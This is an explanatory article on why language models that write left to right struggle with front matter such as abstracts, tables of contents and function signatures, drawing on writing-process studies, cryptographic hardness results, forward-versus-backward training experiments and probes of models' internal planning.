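# How language models generate text whose opening parts people write last

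## How people compose documents and how language models generate them

Many documents open with parts that depend on what comes later. An abstract summarises the paper, a table of contents lists the sections that follow, and the import list at the top of a program names the outside code it uses. People often write these parts last. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, ordinarily writes a document from its first word to its last, so it writes the abstract before the rest of the paper.

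An imaginary ecologist is writing a short paper on whether wide hedgerows hold more bumblebees than narrow ones. She writes the methods section in June, between counts. In September she puts the results together and finds a difference at only three of her four sites. A farmer had mown the fourth, so she goes back and adds this to the methods. She also drops a figure she no longer needs. Then she writes the discussion, followed by an introduction that leads up to the question she can actually answer. She writes the title and abstract last, and the abstract includes the sentence "wide hedgerows held 18% more bumblebees at three of four sites".

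A language model that writes the same paper in one reply starts with the title, then writes the abstract, with its 18% and its three sites out of four, and then the introduction, methods, results and discussion. If the ecologist has pasted her table of counts into the request, the model can take the 18% from there, but it cannot draw on the discussion, which has not been written yet. The model writes the abstract before it is settled which finding the discussion will present first, how much space the mown field will get and how many figures the paper will have.

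A text's composition order is the order in which its author writes the parts, and its presentation order is the order in which a reader meets them. The two orders differ almost completely for the ecologist and are the same for the model. Front matter is any part that appears early in the finished text but depends on later parts. The body is the later text that the front matter summarises, announces, declares or prepares for.

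### Writing one token at a time

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short strings of characters from a fixed list of tens or hundreds of thousands. A common word may be a single token, while a rare one may take three or four. Given the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token on the list comes next. After "wide hedgerows held 18%", the token "more" might get 0.9 and "fewer" 0.05. A program around the model then draws one token according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. The program adds the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until it draws a token that marks the end.

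The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here x₁ is the first token, xₙ is the last, and the bar means "given". The user's request comes before x₁ and counts as given throughout. Only earlier tokens appear to the right of a bar, so the factors for the abstract include the title and the abstract so far, but nothing from the discussion. Generating text this way, without returning to earlier tokens, is called left-to-right generation. Each token constrains the ones after it. Once the abstract contains "three of four sites", the results section must agree or the paper contradicts itself.

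The formula limits which text a model can use, but it doesn't determine how much the model has already computed about what comes later in the paper. Similarly, a person can type a first sentence with the rest of the argument in mind.

Developers train a model on the same task. They have it predict each token of an existing document from the tokens before it, and adjust its internal numbers so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. Most of these documents are finished versions. Lo Sardo, Gravino and colleagues (2023) point out in *Exploitation and exploration in text evolution* that there is little data on how individual texts changed as people wrote them, especially at the scale that language technology needs. The revision histories of Wikipedia articles and software projects are among the exceptions, but the ecologist's published file has the abstract at the top and no sign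 that she wrote it months after the methods. *IRIS* (2026), which presents a tool for browsing document histories, similarly points out that recordings of people writing reveal strategies that aren't visible in the finished text.

### Recordings of people writing

Much of the research on writing starts from a theory that Linda Flower and John R. Hayes published in 1981. Koo, Martin-Boyle and colleagues (2023) summarise its three processes in *Decoding the End-to-end Writing Trajectory in Scholarly Manuscripts*. In planning, the writer generates and organises ideas and sets goals. In translating, the writer turns the plan into sentences. In reviewing, the writer judges the text and changes it. *AToM CoWriter* (Yoshida, Tateno and colleagues, 2026) splits reviewing into evaluating and revising. Any of these processes can interrupt any other, so a writer who stops to fix a sentence may end up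 planning a new section. The text already on the page also influences what the writer does next. Existing text influences a language model's output too, but the model can't go back and change it as a writer can.

Software can record the visible part of the writing process by logging keystrokes. Most keystroke studies cover short tasks, but in *SCHOLAWRITE*, Le, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed real research papers for four months, from November 2023 to February 2024. They recruited ten computer science graduate students at a US university who were writing conference papers in Overleaf, an online editor, and installed a browser extension that compared the text before and after each keystroke. The dataset contains 61,504 writing actions from five projects, all of which became public preprints. The writers added about 119,000 words in total and deleted about 63,000.

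Two annotators labelled each action with one of fifteen intentions, in three groups based on Flower and Hayes. Planning made up roughly 10% of the actions, drafting 65% and revision 25%. The students switched between planning, drafting and revision rather than completing them in order. In 57% of working sessions they pursued three or more different intentions. After noting down ideas, they went on to draft text about half the time. They went straight from drafting to rewording for clarity a fifth of the time, and after rewording they most often returned to drafting.

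The mix also shifted over the life of a paper. Le and colleagues compared the first and last thirds of the projects and found that spells of adding cross-references rose from 8 to 18. Spells of moving text rose from 8 to 29, and spells of adding section headings from 13 to 17, as the writers reorganised their papers for submission. These counts are small, but they are relevant to front matter because the headings in these papers were still changing near the end. A table of contents depends on the headings, and so does a forward reference, which is a mention of something that appears only later, such as "see Section 5".

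The writers in the dataset were all early in their careers and in one field, and only one of the five projects recorded more than one author. The dataset probably undercounts planning, because the extension missed any outline that a student kept on paper or in another program. The labels are good evidence that writers switch constantly between planning, drafting and revising, but they sort edits by purpose and not by section, so they don't show when anyone wrote the abstract.

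Le and colleagues also tested whether models can predict the intention behind a writer's next edit, given the text before that edit. GPT-5, a leading OpenAI model of 2025, scored 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1 (weighted F1, which combines missed and false labels). RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model, scored 0.64 after training on part of the recordings. This is only weak evidence that models learn little from finished texts about how people wrote them, because several next edits were often reasonable and some of RoBERTa's advantage may come from having learned how common each label is.

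Lo Sardo and colleagues looked more directly at where in a text people work. Their 61 participants, mostly researchers, each wrote a popular science essay of at least six paragraphs at workshops in Paris, Vienna and Bern, while the software saved a new version every minute or every three minutes. The writers edited all over the text instead of polishing the opening first and then moving on section by section, which would have appeared as a rising diagonal line in a plot of their edits over time. They edited the first part more than the end, and edits peaked about 30% of the way through the text. Halfway through the process, about 40% of the average author's work would not survive into the final version. The workshops taught editing, which may have encouraged people to revise more than usual.

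Links between distant parts of a text also seem to build up during writing. In *Writing as a Self-Organized Critical Process*, Mikhaylovskiy (2026) replayed keystroke logs of argumentative essays and measured how similar in meaning words were at various distances. In 612 essays of similar final length, after a fifth of the writing time, words 32 to 63 places apart were less similar than chance would predict. By three fifths they were more similar than chance would predict, and they stayed so. Mikhaylovskiy also cautions against inferring writers' thoughts from such logs, because a pause can accompany several mental activities and a writer can review a whole page without touching a key.

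Some people write almost straight through. Dux Speltz, Roeser and colleagues (2026), in *Writing Traits*, had 30 university students write three five-paragraph essays each and sorted the 90 writing processes by behaviour. In 19 of them, the student wrote almost entirely at the end of the growing text and jumped elsewhere about five times on average. In 28, the student jumped about 26 times and revised heavily. The remaining 43 fell between, with much rereading and little revision. The straight-through essays took about 18 minutes and the heavily revised ones about 32, and the researchers found no evidence of a difference in quality. This suggests that writing from beginning to end is not in itself a handicap, at least for a short essay on a general topic. Unlike research papers, though, these essays had no abstract and did not depend on results that the writer was still waiting for.

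People who write straight through may still be following a plan. Koo and colleagues recorded four people for thirty minutes each, and one of them added 886 words, deleted 13 and never went back. Two annotators disagreed almost completely on whether to label this as planning or drafting. Koo and colleagues thought the writer was probably carrying out a plan they had already made in their head.

### Advice on the order of sections

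Scientists can find plenty of advice on when to write the abstract, and much of it matches what the ecologist did. *Structuring your manuscript*, a guide on Springer's website, recommends writing the methods and results while the experiments are still going on, then the introduction, discussion and conclusion, and the title and abstract last, because they draw on all the other sections. *Notes On Writing Effective Empirical Software Engineering Papers* (2025) suggests starting with the results, leaving the introduction until the paper's contributions are stable, and writing the abstract last. A textbook chapter, *Composing the Sections of a Research Paper* (2009), recommends drafting from the middle out. In *Finding your scientific story by writing backwards* (2021), Montagnes, Montagnes and Yang recommend settling the main conclusions first and then writing the results, methods, discussion,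 introduction, abstract and title, in that order. They argue that it is difficult to introduce a topic before fully developing and organising it.

Recommendations don't show how many authors follow them, and other experienced authors recommend something else. Sanes (2019), in *Tell me a story*, observes that many scientists begin with the figures, and advises them to begin with the introduction and the results. Drake and Han (2025), in *How to write a scientific paper in fifteen steps*, have authors first write down the main point as a working title, then list their methods and results, outline the introduction, and only after that interpret what they found. Authors write most of the prose only in step fifteen. ahosier (2019), on a blog for librarians, recalls workshops for new faculty in which the first assignment was to write the abstract, which shocked the participants. According to Science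 Education Research, a website on research and academic writing, an early abstract can help to organise the work, but the author may not know exactly what belongs in it until the report is done.

However, a person who drafts the abstract first can still revise it. Drake and Han note that the working thesis need not become the published title, and an ecologist who finds that a farmer has mown one of her fields can rewrite her opening in a few minutes. A model that writes in one pass also starts with the abstract, as some people do, but it cannot revise the abstract after writing the rest. So more of the difficulty comes from being unable to revise the opening than from writing it early.

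### Front matter in prose, code and proofs

Code and mathematics, like research papers, have early parts that depend on later text. In code, a function signature comes before the function's instructions and gives its name, its inputs and often the type of its output. In mathematics, a lemma is a smaller result that an author proves to help prove a larger one.

| Front matter | What it depends on |
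|---|---|
| Title, abstract, executive summary | The findings and conclusions of the body, and the weight each one gets |
| Introduction | The question that the body turns out to answer |
| Roadmap sentence, table of contents | The number, order and headings of the later sections |
| Announced number of items ("four reasons") | How many items the text goes on to give |
| Cross-reference, figure number, citation number | Where the section, figure or source ends up in the finished order |
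| Import statements, dependency list | Which outside libraries the later code uses |
| Function signature, type declaration | What the implementation needs as input and what it returns |
| Lemma at the start of a proof | The later step that uses the lemma, and how strong a result that step needs |

Many current systems no longer write such documents in a single pass. A model can plan or draft in hidden reasoning, which is text it writes for itself before its visible answer. A model that works as an agent can also edit files, so it can add an import line or rewrite an abstract at the end. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a system that produces research papers in roughly the ecologist's order. It writes the method section first, because its designers considered a correct account of the method the foundation for everything else. It then outlines the paper, writes the full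 draft, and finally rewrites the section on related work. Within each step, the language model still writes from left to right.

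## Why the opening of a finished text can be harder to predict than to write

In probability theory, a language model that starts with the abstract is at no disadvantage. Two calculations give the probability of a document that consists of front matter and a body:

P(front, body) = P(front) · P(body | front) = P(body) · P(front | body)

A language model generates text in the order given by the middle product, starting with the front matter. The ecologist follows the order of the product on the right, writing the abstract last to fit the finished paper. The two products are equal for every document.

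*Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that this holds for any fixed order of the tokens. *Backwards Compatible* (Luo and Love, 2025) illustrates it with "The cat sat on the mat". Whether one starts with "mat" and works backwards or starts with "sat" and jumps around, the six probabilities multiply to the same result. In the proof, each factor is the probability of the tokens so far divided by the probability of the same tokens without the newest one. When these fractions are multiplied, everything cancels except the probability of the whole sentence.

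An example from Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, is small enough to check by hand. It uses the 81 multiplications of two digits from 1 to 9, such as "3 × 4 = 12", all equally likely. Predicting from left to right, a perfect predictor gives the 3 and the 4 a probability of 1/9 each, and the answer is then certain. Predicting from right to left, it gives the final 2 a probability of 12/81, because twelve of the products end in 2. It then gives the 1 a probability of 4/12 and the 4 a probability of 1/4, after which the 3 is certain. The probabilities multiply to 1/81 in both directions.

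So a perfect predictor is just as accurate when it predicts the front matter first. But the equation doesn't include the computation each factor requires, which can differ enormously between the two orders.

### The work of predicting an opening

To give front matter its correct probability, a predictor has to take account of every body that could follow it:

P(front) = Σ P(front, body), added up over all possible bodies

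*The Harmonic Structure of Information Contours* (2025) and *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) both define the probability of an opening as the total probability of all the texts that begin with it. This sum is far too long to compute. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a body of 1,000 tokens, the number of possible bodies has about 4,700 digits. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) describes the same obstacle for endings, where finding the probability that a text ends in the word "love" would require adding up the probabilities of a number of texts that grows exponentially with length.

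Training pushes a language model's next-token probabilities towards the values that a sum over all possible bodies would give, though no model adds up the bodies one by one. For the hedgerow abstract, the model needs a good estimate of how likely "18%" is without writing any of the papers in which the figure might appear. Ordinary text is regular enough that a decent estimate often takes little computation, but cryptography provides texts for which no such shortcut exists.

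A hash function turns a text into a short string of characters that looks random. Computing the hash takes an instant, but recovering an unknown text from its hash is practically impossible if the hash function is good. Suppose someone takes a text, computes its hash and puts the hash above the text on a web page. A model reading from the top has to predict the hash before the text appears. Unless it can guess the text, it can only treat every possible character as about equally likely at each position in the hash.

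A line of text might give the product of two large primes and then the primes themselves. The writer can pick the primes first and multiply them, but a model that has read only the product must factor it to predict the rest. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, prove a version of this. A program that can work in any order can generate such lines quickly and perfectly. If factoring is as hard as cryptographers assume, any efficient left-to-right model fails almost completely once the numbers are long enough. Cao and Vempala conclude that predicting the next token and generating a whole document are equivalent statistically but not computationally. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, had already attributed the limit to the modest amount of computation that standard models do for each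 token.

Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, calculate how many extra bits a model needs to encode texts built with a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a random seed of n bits into a string of 2n bits that no efficient test can distinguish from random bits. Each text consists of the long string followed by its seed. Such texts are easy to produce and easy to compress to n bits, since the string can be rebuilt from the seed. Yet every efficient next-token model needs almost n bits more than the minimum to encode them. If the seed came first, a model could compute the string from it and would not need the extra bits.

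These results assume that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. Most cryptographers believe they do, but nobody has proved it. Mazor and colleagues show that if they did not exist, any good compression method could be turned into a nearly perfect next-token model, whatever order the text came in. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proves a related theorem. The order of two pieces of data doesn't change how hard they are to predict for an observer with unlimited computing power, but when a one-way function links them, an observer with limited computing power finds the output followed by the input harder to predict than the input followed by the output.

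### Small models trained on one-way data

Papadopoulos and colleagues trained models with 405 million parameters (adjustable numbers) on 100 million lines, each containing two primes below 100,000 and their product. They measured loss in nats, where a token with predicted probability p adds ln(1/p) to the loss. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 17.64 nats per line in either direction. The model that read the primes first had a loss of 22.2 nats, and all of the excess came from imperfect multiplication. The model that read the product first had a loss of about 30 nats. It gained only 0.57 nats of information about the larger prime from the product, less than the answer to one yes-or-no question can provide. Once it had that prime, it predicted the other almost perfectly.

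Finzi and colleagues found a similar gap with Rule 30, a simple rule for updating a row of black and white cells that researchers believe is hard to run backwards. Models reached the theoretical minimum loss when they saw the starting row first and then the row eight steps later, but not when they saw the later row first. In another experiment, the researchers hid some of the starting cells, and the computation needed for training grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. This is roughly as expected if the model had to try every possible combination of hidden cells, which is a small version of the sum over bodies.

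A model can also learn more from text in an order that is harder to predict. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written either with the moves first and then the final position, or with the final position first and then the moves. The final position follows directly from the moves, but working out the moves from the position is harder. The models trained with the position first had a higher loss, but by the researchers' measure they learned more about the structure of the game, and they also did better on new chess tasks. The difference vanished when the models were trained with little computation. Finished papers, with their abstracts at the top, may similarly train models to infer how a text will develop, although chess is only indirect evidence of this.

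### The dispute over hashes and primes

In an online debate about GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, AI safety researchers disagreed about what such examples prove. One side argued against the common belief that a model trained to imitate human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it. A list of products and their prime factors is enough to refute this belief, because a perfect predictor of the list would need an ability that the list's writer never had. The same side then discussed more ordinary text. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in the natural world, and a polished paragraph may have taken someone hours to write, while the model has to predict it in a single reading. They concluded that predicting text is a harder task than being a human.

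Critics accepted the examples but not the conclusion. One objected that the conclusion compares a task with a person. Human brains also predict sensory input, and doing that perfectly would be as hard as predicting all text perfectly. What a system learns depends on its limits and on where effort helps. That people would love to predict lottery numbers, for example, tells us very little about them.

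Another critic imagined a game of rock, paper, scissors in which a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption. However hard that is, a player who wins a third of the games, the rate expected from guessing, hasn't learned to do it.

A third exchange concerned whether a model could predict the hash itself. If a model can guess the text that follows, it can compute the hash of its guess, so a hash placed before a text is unpredictable only if the text is hard to guess. Even raising the probability of the right hash from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁰ would lower the loss a little. The reply was that training would in practice favour the simpler method of predicting each character at its usual frequency.

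The researcher who made the original argument eventually agreed that the broad comparison between the two kinds of task was false, and said the argument was only meant to rebut the belief that imitating people limits a model to their level of ability. That narrower point still holds. Predicting a text can take more ability than writing it did, especially when the opening was easy to derive from the rest of the text and the writer added it last. This doesn't mean a model will acquire that ability. A model that can't predict a hash will produce a string with the right length and characters that doesn't match the text below it. Similarly, it can write an abstract containing a number that looks like those in other abstracts but has no basis in the paper.

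The main theorem of Cao and Vempala also gives a mathematical reason not to treat every document like a hash. It concerns recurrent neural networks, an older type of language model that reads a text step by step while updating a working memory. They show that training on next-token prediction alone can produce a model whose continuations of real documents pass any check of limited size that looks at no more than k new tokens. The required model size grows only moderately with k and doesn't depend on the length of the document. This helps explain why models write coherent text over long stretches. However, the bound on the model's running time grows exponentially with k, so the theorem doesn't rule out that tasks such as factoring take too long to be practical. The theorem also assumes a real opening, so it offers less reassurance about a long body that follows an opening the model wrote itself.

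### When an opening has to be a guess

Finzi and colleagues discuss an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. To predict the name of the murderer near the end of a detective novel, a model has to solve the case from the clues. The novelist may have chosen the murderer first and invented the clues afterwards. A model writing a new detective novel can do the same, with any character as the murderer. How hard it is to write an opening first therefore depends on where the body's content comes from.

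Sometimes the prompt already contains the content, like the ecologist's table of counts, but the model still has to do any arithmetic the abstract needs before it writes the 18%. This is easy with four sites but may not be with four thousand rows.

In other cases the model is free to invent the content. If an essay opens with "there are four reasons to keep bees", four reasons have to follow, but nothing outside the essay determines which four. The model draws an opening from P(front) and then a body from P(body | front). It can't change the opening in the same pass, so the body has to match it, but any opening will do if the model can write such a body. A promise to prove a theorem in three lines is different, because the model can't choose how long the shortest proof is.

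Writing the opening first forces a model to guess only when the opening depends on a computation that the model has not done, or on facts that nobody has established yet. Suppose someone asks a model to work through a long simulation by hand and to put a summary of the outcome at the top. If the model gives the correct outcome a probability of 0.3 when it writes the summary, 70% of its summaries will be wrong. The working below a wrong summary will either contradict it or, perhaps worse, contain errors that make the two agree. Many real documents mix content that requires guessing with content that doesn't. An abstract may contain a sample size from the prompt, a freely chosen emphasis and a result that the model has yet to calculate.

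Some older experiments suggest that the guesses lean towards familiar text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 tasks with a single correct answer and varied how common that answer would be as a piece of text. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. In one example it counted 29 letters as 30, a number that appears much more often in writing. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the percentages are out of date. The pull towards familiar text was strong even though the prompts in these tasks held everything needed for the answer, and it is unlikely to be weaker when the prompt doesn't settle the answer.

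### The likeliest opening and the likeliest document

Always picking the most probable opening can also lead a model away from the most probable document. Suppose a request allows two abstracts. One reports mixed results, has a probability of 0.6, and could be followed by any of six equally likely bodies, so each complete paper with that abstract has a probability of 0.6 ÷ 6 = 0.1. The other reports a clear result, has a probability of 0.4, and fits only one body, so that complete paper also has a probability of 0.4. The model will choose the abstract with mixed results, even though the paper with the clear result is four times as probable as any other.

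Plain sampling avoids this problem because it draws each abstract, and so each paper, in proportion to its probability. But many systems sharpen the probabilities at each step, making likely tokens even likelier. Suppose a system squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. If it does this at the abstract, the mixed results come up 69% of the time. If it could do the same to the seven complete papers, the clear result would come up 73% of the time. Sharpening at each step favours openings with many possible continuations. This may be one reason for vague introductions, though the example shows only that this can happen. The most probable document is also not necessarily the best one.

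*Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) proves that finding the most likely document is NP-hard in general, which means at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. The proof uses the same kind of splitting as the two abstracts. Its model first writes a random string of zeros and ones, which stands for a possible solution to a logic puzzle. If the solution is correct, the text ends there. Otherwise, one of two tokens follows with equal chance, so each complete text with a wrong solution is half as probable as one with a correct solution. Anyone who could always find the most likely text could therefore solve the puzzle.

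Pachet and Roy also show that it is intractable in general to make a fixed left-to-right model fit its text exactly to something that comes later, such as a prescribed ending. Fitting text to a given beginning is easy, because the model continues from there. The difficulty of fitting text to a later part is one reason developers have built separate models that can fill in text in any order.

### How commitments add up

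A long document makes many commitments in its opening pages. Suppose an introduction makes twenty, such as promised topics, stated results and announced definitions, and the model honours each of them 98% of the time. If the failures are independent, the share of documents without a contradiction is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

About a third of the documents would contradict their introduction somewhere, even though the model seems likely to keep any one commitment. For 95% of documents to have no contradictions, the model would have to keep each commitment about 99.7% of the time.

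Real failures are probably not independent. A single departure from the plan may break several commitments in the same document, which leaves more of the other documents intact. The share of documents free of contradictions would be 98% if all twenty commitments always failed together, and 60% if no two ever failed in the same document. The 98% success rate assumed for each commitment is only an illustration, but the calculation explains why a model can have a low error rate per sentence and a high error rate per document.

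### Training forward, backward and in shuffled order

If ordinary text were much harder to predict in one order than another, models trained in different orders should perform differently. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made a similar comparison with people in 1951, asking them to guess the letters of a text one by one, forwards and backwards. According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, Shannon found the backward task "subjectively much more difficult", although people's scores were only slightly worse.

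Papadopoulos and colleagues repeated the comparison with neural networks. In their main experiment, they trained models with 405 million parameters to predict either the next token or the previous one. For English, the forward loss was 2.88 nats per token and the backward loss was 0.76% higher. For French, the backward loss was 2.65% higher. The forward loss was also lower for every other language they tested. The gap tended to widen with longer stretches of text and larger models, which suggests that it is related to links between distant parts of a text. The smallest English model, with 4.9 million parameters, was slightly better at predicting backwards.

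Luo and colleagues criticised this and other studies for comparing texts that were not strictly the same, for instance because the researchers had split reversed text into different tokens. Papadopoulos and colleagues had checked the effect of tokenisation and found no difference. Luo and colleagues then ran a stricter test. They trained 27 models of the 2019 GPT-2 design on 1.3 billion tokens from neuroscience papers, in forward, backward or a fixed shuffled order, and compared their predictions on 9,413 new texts. The table shows the average gap between the other models and the forward models, divided by how much that gap varied from text to text.

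| Order | 124 million parameters | 355 million | 774 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Shuffled | 2.38 | 2.06 | 2.15 |

The forward models did better in every comparison, but forward and backward models had trouble with largely the same texts, with a correlation above 0.99. They were also about equally good at telling real neuroscience abstracts from versions with altered results. Shuffling the text hurt performance far more than reversing it. Luo and colleagues link this to the models' tendency to attend to nearby and very distant tokens, which suits normal text better than scrambled text.

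*Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) argues that the training objective favors neither direction. This is true of the best achievable loss, which is the same whether a model predicts text forwards or backwards. Real models have a higher loss than this, and the experiments show that the gap is slightly larger when they predict backwards.

These small gaps are weak evidence about abstracts, because reversing a paper moves the abstract after the body but also reverses every sentence, and the two effects can't be separated. A closer test would move only the front matter and leave the sentences intact, much as researchers have reordered the steps of mathematical proofs. Average loss can also hide large errors in the abstract. If having to guess the results added five nats to the loss on each of ten tokens in the abstract of a 6,000-token paper, the average would rise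 by less than 0.01 nats per token, and the abstract could still be wrong about all of the paper's findings.

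## What a model's internal state reveals about text it has not yet written

When a model writes a paper, the abstract stays in its context while it writes the body. The two may match only because the body followed the abstract, so a match doesn't show that the model had worked out the paper in advance. To find out what a model anticipated about a text, researchers examine its internal state before it writes that text.

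A model processes each token through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. For each token, every layer produces a list of numbers, often several thousand long, which can affect later layers and the processing of later tokens. These numbers make up the internal state, and anticipation is any information in them about text the model has not yet written. The numbers are unlabeled, so researchers train a probe, a small classifier or regression that predicts one property from them.

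### Training and testing a probe

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, used a simple kind of probe to test whether a model's internal state at the start of a response contains the response's final length. They gave a model 100 prompts, let it answer each one and recorded how long the answers were. They also saved the internal state at the first token of each answer. The probe predicts the length as a weighted sum:

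predicted length = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d·h_d + b

Here h₁ to h_d are the numbers from one layer. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to bring the predictions close to the actual lengths, and leaves the language model unchanged. With thousands of weights and only 100 answers, a probe could fit the training data perfectly by chance, so the method penalises large weights and tests the probe on answers left out of training. Zhang and colleagues trained on four fifths of the answers, tested on the rest, and rotated the groups until every answer had been tested. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual lengths. A probe that predicts a category, such as which animal will appear in a story, works similarly but gives a probability for each category.

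A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. For example, if requests with large tables tend to produce long papers, a probe could predict a paper's length from traces of the table's size, even if those traces didn't affect the length. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) review other criticisms in *Internal Planning in Language Models*. A powerful probe may learn to work out the answer itself instead of reading it from the model, and earlier studies found probes that recovered properties the model didn't need for its task.

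A stronger test is to change the internal state and see whether the text changes. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), Jung, Kim and colleagues had four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters write 500 stories each from the prompt "Write a long story". Another model divided the stories into events, about twelve per story, and labelled each event by whether it changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. In all four models, probes predicted the type of the next event better than the overall frequencies of the types did. The researchers then took the direction in the internal state that the probe associated with changes in relationships and added it at every token while a model called OLMo wrote new stories. At the second-highest strength, the share of events that changed a relationship rose by 17 percentage points. Subtracting the same direction lowered it by 24 points.

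The same intervention failed in Gemma, the model with the most accurate probes. At higher strengths, adding and subtracting the direction both reduced the share of relationship events, and much of the text broke down. The OLMo result shows that a push in this direction changes the stories, but it doesn't show that OLMo relies on the direction without intervention. Jung and colleagues mention a stricter standard, under which such information counts as a plan only if it affects both the later text and the words that prepare for it.

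### Length, reasoning steps and story choices

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, tested how much of a whole response they could predict from the internal state at the end of the prompt. Their main experiments used four chat models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and their base versions. One set of probes, which were small neural networks, predicted the length of answers to ordinary questions, up to 1,000 tokens. Another predicted the number of steps in solutions to maths problems, up to eight. In a story task, a model read an opening sentence and added one that introduced an animal, and the probe predicted which of the model's four most frequent choices the animal would be.

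The probes' predictions of length and step count correlated strongly with the actual values in the chat models, and more weakly in the base models. The probes also predicted the animals better than random guessing. They still worked when Dong and colleagues trained them on one dataset and tested them on another, though less accurately. Within each model family, they worked better on larger models.

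The story result is weaker evidence of planning than it may sound, because the "story" is a single added sentence. Dong and colleagues also enlarged their data with responses cut off a few tokens before the animal's name. A parrot is easier to guess after "a chatty" than at the end of the prompt, so the scores may overstate how early the model's choice of animal can be predicted.

Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the length of their answers before writing them. The base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the actual lengths, and most chat models did only slightly better. The probes were far more accurate. Front matter that announces something about the body has to state it in words, and a model can't always state what a probe can find.

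Zhang and colleagues probed the first and last tokens of responses from three versions of the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B. At the first token, almost nothing about the final length could be predicted from the early layers, but the probes' accuracy rose sharply around layer 10. At the last token, where the probe only has to estimate the length of the existing text, accuracy was already high at layer 2. The version trained with LARFT, which rewards a model for meeting a requested length and teaches it to count the words it has written, had the highest correlation at the first token.

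However, every prompt asked for a specific length, between 128 and 512 words, so a probe may have picked up the requested number. LARFT had reduced this model's average deviation from requested lengths from about 31% to 11% on the wider benchmark, which makes the requested number a better guide to the actual length. This alone could explain the higher correlation. The same study also found that teaching models only to count words in finished text barely changed how well they met a requested length, which supports the distinction between having information and using it. One model's score went from 46.0 to 46.8 out of 100, and another's from 40.9 to 40.7.

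### The coming paragraph

The expected length of a response reveals little about its content. In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the whole next paragraph from the model's internal state at the paragraph break before it. They tested two methods on Llama 3.2 3B, a small chat model. In the first, they put that state into a second copy of the model, which had no other text to read, and let it continue writing. In the second, they trained a linear map from the state to a numerical summary of the next paragraph, then used a separate program to turn the summary back into words.

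For comparison, they also gave the model only the first few tokens of the real paragraph and measured how well it continued from there. The table shows the similarity to the real paragraph, the share of predictions on at least a related subject, and the share with matching details and some supporting facts.

| What the prediction had to go on | Similarity (0 to 1) | Related subject | Matching details |
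|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 | 4% | – |
| First five tokens of the paragraph | 0.50 | – | 17% |
| Internal state, continued by a copy of the model | 0.43 | 43% | 15% |
| Internal state, read by the linear map | 0.55 | 76% | 3% |
| All the preceding text | 0.82 | 99% | 79% |

51% of predictions made from the first ten tokens were on a related subject. Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that the internal state at the paragraph break gives about as much information as the first 5 to 10 tokens of the coming paragraph, which is often enough to identify its subject but seldom its details.

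They then trained a similar map to predict an outline of the entire response from the internal state just after the prompt. A model would need something close to such an outline to summarise a document before writing it. The predicted subject matched the real one at least moderately in 54% of cases, but only 24% of the predicted outlines shared even minimal detail with the real outline. A small model like this may lack the information, or may encode it in a form that a linear map can't extract.

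Information about the next paragraph also appeared late. The researchers took 20 texts by Gemma 2 9B, each with two paragraphs on different topics, and generated continuations from the internal state at tokens near the paragraph break. The continuations' similarity to the second topic was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. If the prompt names both topics, the model can retrieve the second one from the prompt when it reaches the second paragraph, so it has little need to carry that topic through the first. The result is therefore better evidence about when a model retrieves a topic than about how far ahead it could plan.

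### Reasoning paths and unused continuations

When front matter states a result, it matters whether the model has the answer before it writes the reasoning. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied how two models reasoned on 12 tasks. One was Qwen3-32B, and the other was a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on those tasks. They used probes to try to predict the final answer, the length of the reasoning and each of the next eight tokens.

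In one task, models went through a sequence one digit at a time to determine whether a digit appeared an even or odd number of times. The table shows the probability that the probe gave the correct answer as the count neared its end, where 0.5 is chance.

| Model | Two digits left | One digit left | All digits counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained 7B model | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.94 |

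The prompt contained the whole sequence from the start, but the answer was readable in the model's internal state only once the model had finished writing out the count, so a summary written before the count would have been a guess.

On questions about common sense and general knowledge, the probes found signs of the answer within the first few tokens of reasoning. These early answers were less accurate than the ones the model gave when it had to answer without reasoning, and much less accurate than the ones it gave after reasoning. Xu and colleagues interpret them as a rough impression of the answer rather than the result of a plan.

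The probes also revealed little about the path the reasoning would take. For the trained model, the probe's top five guesses included the actual token more than half the time only for the next two tokens. Accuracy then fell, except in tasks such as digit counting, where the reasoning follows a regular pattern.

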